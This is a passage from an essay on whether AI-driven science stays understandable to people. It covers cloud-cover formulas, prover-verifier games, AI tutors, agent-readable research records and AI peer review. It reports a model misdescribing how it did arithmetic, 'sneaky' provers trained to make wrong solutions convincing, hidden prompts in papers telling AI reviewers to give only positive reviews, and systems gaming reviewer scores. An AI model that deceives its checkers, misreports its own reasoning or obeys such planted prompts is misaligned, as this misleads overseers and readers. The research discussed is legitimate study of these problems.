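These experiments also began with concepts people already had, including flattery and wrong answers, and the researchers chose the examples. The experiments show that a person and a model can share a new word, but not that a model can use one to teach a concept people lack. Nor has this been shown for the software that Pierucci and colleagues described in 2026, which puts activations into ordinary language and tries to reconstruct them. The best new term for a machine's discovery so far may be "path identity", which physicists coined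 after working out the explanation themselves.

### When a good explanation is the wrong one

A fluent teacher could give a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with why a result holds. Language models do misdescribe their own workings. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1, the method children learn at school.

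That answer misdescribed how the model did the calculation, but it correctly explains why 36 + 59 = 95. Anyone can check the school method without knowing how Claude works. Similarly, a scientist who wants to understand a detector needs to know why it works, but may not need to know how the program found it. The case for asking a machine to explain is therefore stronger in science than in safety research, where people need to know what caused the system's behaviour.

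The explanation could still be wrong about the world, too. A teacher might attribute the supernova detector's sensitivity to its unusual lasers, and a student who knew how those lasers worked might be satisfied. But if the lasers were the reason, making the mirrors too heavy to move would have little effect. In the simulation, this removes the amplification, so the student would know that the teacher was wrong. If an explanation predicts what happens when somebody changes one part, people can test it without trusting the teacher's fluency.

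Physicists could run that test quickly because they had a reliable simulator, built on known physics and independent of the program that found the design. Much of biology has no such simulator. To check an AI teacher's claim that a drug works by blocking a particular protein, researchers might have to breed animals without the protein and see whether the drug still helps them, which could take months.

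## What AI research is rewarded for

Training an AI system can take millions of scored attempts, so developers can't wait months to find out whether each explanation is right. They reward results that a computer can grade quickly, such as a prediction that comes true or a proof that passes a checker. Training then improves only what raises the score. The Othello models, for example, often got the board wrong because their training rewarded only legal moves.

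The table compares four things that developers could reward.

| Reward | What the score measures | What it leaves open | Separation it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate prediction | Error on data the system hasn't seen | Whether the system has a theory, and in what form | Unreadable findings, and untranslatable ones if any exist |
| Formal check | Whether every step of a proof follows | How long the proof is and which ideas it uses | Verified findings that nobody understands |
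| Short description | Bits needed to write down a theory and correct its errors | The concepts and language of the theory | Unfamiliar findings, or unreadable ones in a private code |
| Successful teaching | How much a student improves after a lesson | Who the student is | Unfamiliar findings if the student is a person, unreadable ones if it is a model |

None of these rewards makes it inevitable that AI-driven science will diverge from human science. A system rewarded only for predicting rain might still find a short equation, if that predicted best. But if a rule with 10,000 terms predicted slightly better, the system would earn more for that rule, because brevity isn't rewarded.

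### Physics in reverse

Shalyt and colleagues argue that a preference for accurate prediction has already changed what AI contributes to physics. They describe human physics as moving from predicting patterns, as Mayan astronomers did, to finding laws that fitted the data, such as Kepler's, and then to building theories on principles, such as relativity. AI started at the second of these stages, with early programs such as BACON, Eureqa and SINDy that searched data for explicit equations. Its most visible successes since then, including AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, predict very accurately without stating any equation. In this they resemble the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that used gears to predict eclipses without a theory of gravity.

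Shalyt and colleagues attribute this reversal to people's incentives and practical choices, not to any law of AI development. They admit that the history was less tidy than their outline. Ptolemy thought his astronomy rested on principles, and Kepler regarded his laws as real explanations. Maxwell worked towards his field equations using a mechanical model of vortices that physicists later discarded. Shalyt and colleagues judge a discovery by whether it compresses more phenomena into a simpler structure.

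Their claim of a reversal is mainly about which results get the most attention. Their evidence is a selection of prominent examples, not a count of everything AI has done in physics, and the search for equations never stopped. They mention a formula for the concentration of dark matter that came from such a search, and formulas for particle collisions that language models helped to find. They also describe the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that came from Anthropic's Fable model. It looked opaque at first, but people worked out how it was built and generalised it in geometric terms.

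Shalyt and colleagues see a drawback in relying on predictors. When a theory fails, scientists can look for the assumption responsible and sometimes replace the whole theory, but developers can only retrain a failed predictor that has no explicit structure. Shalyt and colleagues also think that no AI system has yet made a discovery by introducing a new principle or a new mathematical framework.

But a simpler theory may not always exist. Physicists can often describe a gas without following its molecules because the large-scale behaviour depends on only a few averages. In much of chemistry and biology, small and large scales are harder to separate, and Shalyt and colleagues accept that accurate predictions without an explanation may be the best anyone can get there. They don't know whether protein folding is such a case or scientists have missed the underlying law.

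### A formula and a network for clouds

Predicting cloud cover allows a direct comparison between a formula and a neural network. Climate models usually divide the atmosphere into cells 50 to 100 kilometres across, much bigger than most clouds, so they need a rule that uses each cell's average conditions to estimate how much of it is cloudy. In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023) took data from a simulation with cells 2.5 kilometres across, averaged it over cells of about 80 kilometres, and used it to look for a better rule.

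They used symbolic regression, a method that searches for formulas. The user chooses operations such as addition and multiplication, and the program combines them into random formulas. It keeps those that are short and fit the data well, then mixes and alters them to produce the next generation. From about 600 results, the researchers selected formulas that were accurate, interpretable and mostly consistent with physics. The one they analysed has 11 adjustable numbers. For a cell that contains some cloud water or ice, it has the form

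cloud cover = A + B − 1/(w/1.16 + i/0.31 + 1.06)

where A depends on humidity and temperature, B depends on how humidity changes with height, and w and i are the milligrams of cloud water and ice in each kilogram of air. Results below 0 count as 0, and those above 1 count as 1. At the average temperature of −16 °C, A is about 0.44 + 1.16h + 2.03h², where h is the relative humidity minus 0.60.

Suppose a cell at that temperature has 10 milligrams of cloud water, no ice, and the same humidity at every height, so that B is zero. At 60% humidity the formula gives a cloud cover of 34%, and at 80% it gives 65%. A reader can also see from the formula itself that a milligram of ice counts for nearly four times as much as a milligram of water.

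Grundner and his team also trained neural networks on the same data. The most accurate had three layers of 64 units, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers in total.

| Model | Inputs | Adjustable numbers | Mean squared error | Typical error in cloud cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 5 | 11 | 103.95 | 10.2 percentage points |
| Neural network | 24 | about 10,000 | 30.51 | 5.5 percentage points |

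Measured by typical error (the square root of the mean squared error), the network was nearly twice as accurate as the formula, but part of its advantage came from having more inputs. A network with the same five inputs as the formula explained 96.2% of the variation in cloud cover, compared with 94.0% for the formula and about 98.2% for the network with 24 inputs. So about half of the gap comes from using a formula instead of a network. Both the formula and the 24-input network were much more accurate than the rule then used in the ICON climate model, whose typical error was as high as 25 points on similar data, according to *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value* (2024).

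A reward for short descriptions would sometimes favour the network over the formula. The full description includes the corrections needed to recover the data, and these are smaller for the network. If errors follow a bell curve, the network saves ½ log₂(103.95/30.51), or about 0.88 bits, per observation. Its extra 10,000 numbers take 320,000 bits to write down at 32 bits each, so the network becomes the shorter description after about 360,000 observations. The simulation supplied about 290 million, although neighbouring cells are so alike that they contain much less information than 290 million independent observations would.

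The researchers saw a similar pattern when they applied the models to ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations. After they adjusted each model to a single column of air at one moment, the formula had a squared error of 148, and the best networks had 200. With a year of data, the best networks had a lower error than the formula. A machine with few observations would therefore benefit from a short formula as much as a person would, but a machine with plenty of data might not need one.

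The formula was also easier to repair. In about 1% of cases it predicted more cloud as the air became drier. The researchers worked out exactly when this happened and corrected it without losing accuracy. The large network made the same kind of mistake at humidities above 95%, and the researchers thought a similar repair would be difficult. This advantage of the formula hardly affects a score based on average error.

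The two approaches can be combined. The researchers found the formula's five inputs by training a series of networks and seeing which measurements helped most. *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value* recommends this order, in which scientists first use a network to see how much improvement is possible and then look for a simple equation that keeps most of it. Working this way could undo the reversal that Shalyt and colleagues describe.

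Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model*, later tested the formula in the ICON climate model against the model's old rule, after automatically tuning both versions. The formula reduced the error in cloud cover by 15.4% globally and by 75.8% over the Southern Ocean without slowing the model, but it worsened the existing excess of cloud over Canada and Greenland. These results show that the readable formula is useful. The comparison didn't include a neural network, so it doesn't show whether the formula beats an opaque rule in practice.

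### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Developers can also reward a system for making its work easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at OpenAI with school arithmetic problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first rewarded a language model only for right answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

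The researchers then trained two models against each other. The prover, a large model, was told to be either helpful or sneaky and wrote solutions. The verifier, a much smaller model, scored how convincing each solution was. The researchers rewarded the prover for convincing solutions that were correct when it was told to be helpful and wrong when it was told to be sneaky. In each round, they trained a new verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, including wrong ones from earlier rounds, then trained the prover against it.

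Over these rounds the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgements. By the end, the prover's solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct. The contractors also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study with some design flaws. Training worked when the verifier had used a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but it was unstable when the verifier had used a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

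This kind of training makes solutions easier to check, but someone can check a solution without fully understanding it. The contractors had to decide whether a solution was correct, and nobody asked them to explain it or apply its method to another problem. The problems were also school arithmetic, so the contractors already knew the concepts involved.

### The price of readability

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers: 60% compared with 80%, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner and his co-authors called this loss a legibility tax and suggested that a model might avoid it by doing its reasoning separately from the proof it shows people.

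Kim and Lee tried a version of that idea. They trained one model, the solver, only to get right answers, and a second, the translator, to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier could check it, without changing the answer. As in the original game, a sneaky version of the translator tried to make wrong answers convincing.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
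| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

Separating the two jobs removed nearly all of the loss. The comparison with the ordinary game probably overstates the benefit, because the ordinary game's prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may explain part of its poor score. They also used small, old models and didn't test the translations on people. The translations generally became shorter and better organised, but nobody measured whether they were easier to check.

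A translation counted as faithful if it reached the same final answer, so it could use a different argument from the solver's. This may not matter to a scientist who wants to know why a result holds, as long as the new argument is sound. But the translation might leave out any unfamiliar concept the solver used to reach the answer.

Judging from these numbers, readability seems to reduce accuracy mainly when the same piece of work has to both produce a result and explain it. The 11-number formula has to be both the forecast and the explanation, and the single prover has to solve a problem and present it clearly in the same text. A laboratory that keeps a separate readable version can leave its best system as accurate as before. For the clouds, the readable version would explain most but not all of what the network can predict. Somebody also has to pay for it, so readability is limited more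 often by cost than by what is possible.

### Teaching a weaker model

A solution can be easy to check without being useful to a learner. One that said only "the answer is 5" would be very short but wouldn't teach the method. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether written reasoning helps a weaker model solve the same problem. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They then showed two small models increasingly long opening sections of each piece and recorded how often the small models answered correctly.

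More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked 11th of 12 for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was third for accuracy, at 70%, and first for helpfulness. The rankings changed little when the researchers left out everything after the right answer first appeared, so the small models weren't just copying the answer.

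Rewards for brevity and for teaching can also conflict. Magistral-Small wrote some of the shortest reasoning and ranked last for helpfulness. Kimi's reasoning was long and repetitive. Training a model to write less might therefore make it a worse teacher, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

Developers have started to reward teaching directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), a teacher model earns a reward when its explanation makes the correct solution more probable for a student model. This alone could reward hints that make the answer more probable without giving the student a logical path to it. To limit such leaps, a second part of the reward penalises any step to which the student assigns too low a probability, given the question and the steps so far.

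*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) describes tutoring models that are rewarded for how much a student learns, and finds that this reward can favour either teaching or simply giving the answer, depending on how developers measure learning. The student in training was a language model with fixed weights and no human working memory, emotions or childhood misconceptions. A tutor trained on a single student might just adapt to that student's quirks. Such tutors practise on questions with known answers, so they are far from the Teacher AI that Krenn and Champion propose.

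### Records written for agents

If other machines are the main users of a finding, developers have less reason to reward explanations that suit people. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary papers leave out much of what AI agents need. They found that only 45.4% of the 8,921 details needed to reproduce 23 machine-learning papers were fully specified. Papers also rarely report failures, so each agent may repeat them. Failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the cost of 24,008 agent runs on research tasks.

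One proposal is to replace the research paper with a folder of linked files called an Agent-Native Research Artifact. Its four parts contain the claims and the reasoning behind them, the code and its settings, the project's history (including dead ends), and the raw results. A conventional paper would become one summary of this record, written for people. With these folders, agents correctly answered 93.7% of questions about the research, compared with 72.4% when they had the paper and its code. They reproduced 64.4% of the results, compared with 57.4%. Records of past failures sped up new work but sometimes discouraged a capable agent from trying anything different.

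Liu and colleagues describe the folder as "designed not to be read, but to be operated". It is still an external representation, mostly in plain text, and a scientist could use it to find a failed experiment that a paper would have left out. But the format saves space by removing hedges and connecting phrases, which help human readers follow an argument. The tests scored only agents, so they don't show whether people would learn more or less from the format.

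*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests publishing such records alongside readable reports. It warns that experts may be unable to understand the long logs agents produce, so relying mainly on these records could hinder human oversight. A journal could avoid this by requiring both, though its editors would then have to check that the report matches the record.

### AI reviewers

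Scientists are also rewarded for passing peer review, since they need publications to get jobs and grants. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article in *Management Science*, describes journals that struggle to identify good work and make timely decisions as AI increases the number of submissions. Overloaded reviewers make less reliable decisions, which encourages authors to submit more weak papers and adds to the load. The article proposes adding AI to the review process, but says that doing so well will take careful design and experiments.

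Reviewers already use AI, with or without permission. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a leading AI conference, Nitya Thakkar and colleagues had a language model suggest improvements to draft reviews. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. Pangram Labs estimated that about a fifth of the reviews for the next year's conference were written entirely by AI. Pangram sells AI-detection software, so it has an interest in the result.

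According to *Peer review in the age of machines*, a fully automated platform called aiXiv can handle thousands of submissions and review them in a few minutes, while conventional review takes months or years. Critics worry that persuasive machine-written papers will pass its filters without enough scrutiny. Some human authors have already tried to exploit AI reviewers. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 papers containing hidden prompts for AI systems, such as instructions to give only positive reviews.

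You, Cao and Gurevych (2026) argue in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* that AI reviewers should verify a paper's claims instead of imitating the reviews people write. Liu and colleagues similarly propose that software should check the structure of a record and rerun experiments, while people judge its significance, originality and taste. If this worked, human reviewers could spend their time on the questions that software handles badly. But software would also determine which claims counted as verified, and people might stop learning how to check them.

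Heidari and Mohseni cite a warning from Hochberg and Thrall that science may reorganise itself around AI evaluators. Nobody would have to plan this. If AI reviewers gave higher scores to papers with structured records, authors would put more effort into the records and less into the prose. Their AI systems could then learn through repeated trials what raises the reviewers' scores, whether or not it improves the research.

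Kirchner and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by training a prover only to convince a fixed verifier. They counted the attack as successful when fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable until the fourth round of training. Verifiers ten times that size resisted every attack they tried after the initial round, although a longer attack might still have worked. A journal that kept the same AI reviewer for years would give authors far more time to find the reviewer's weaknesses.
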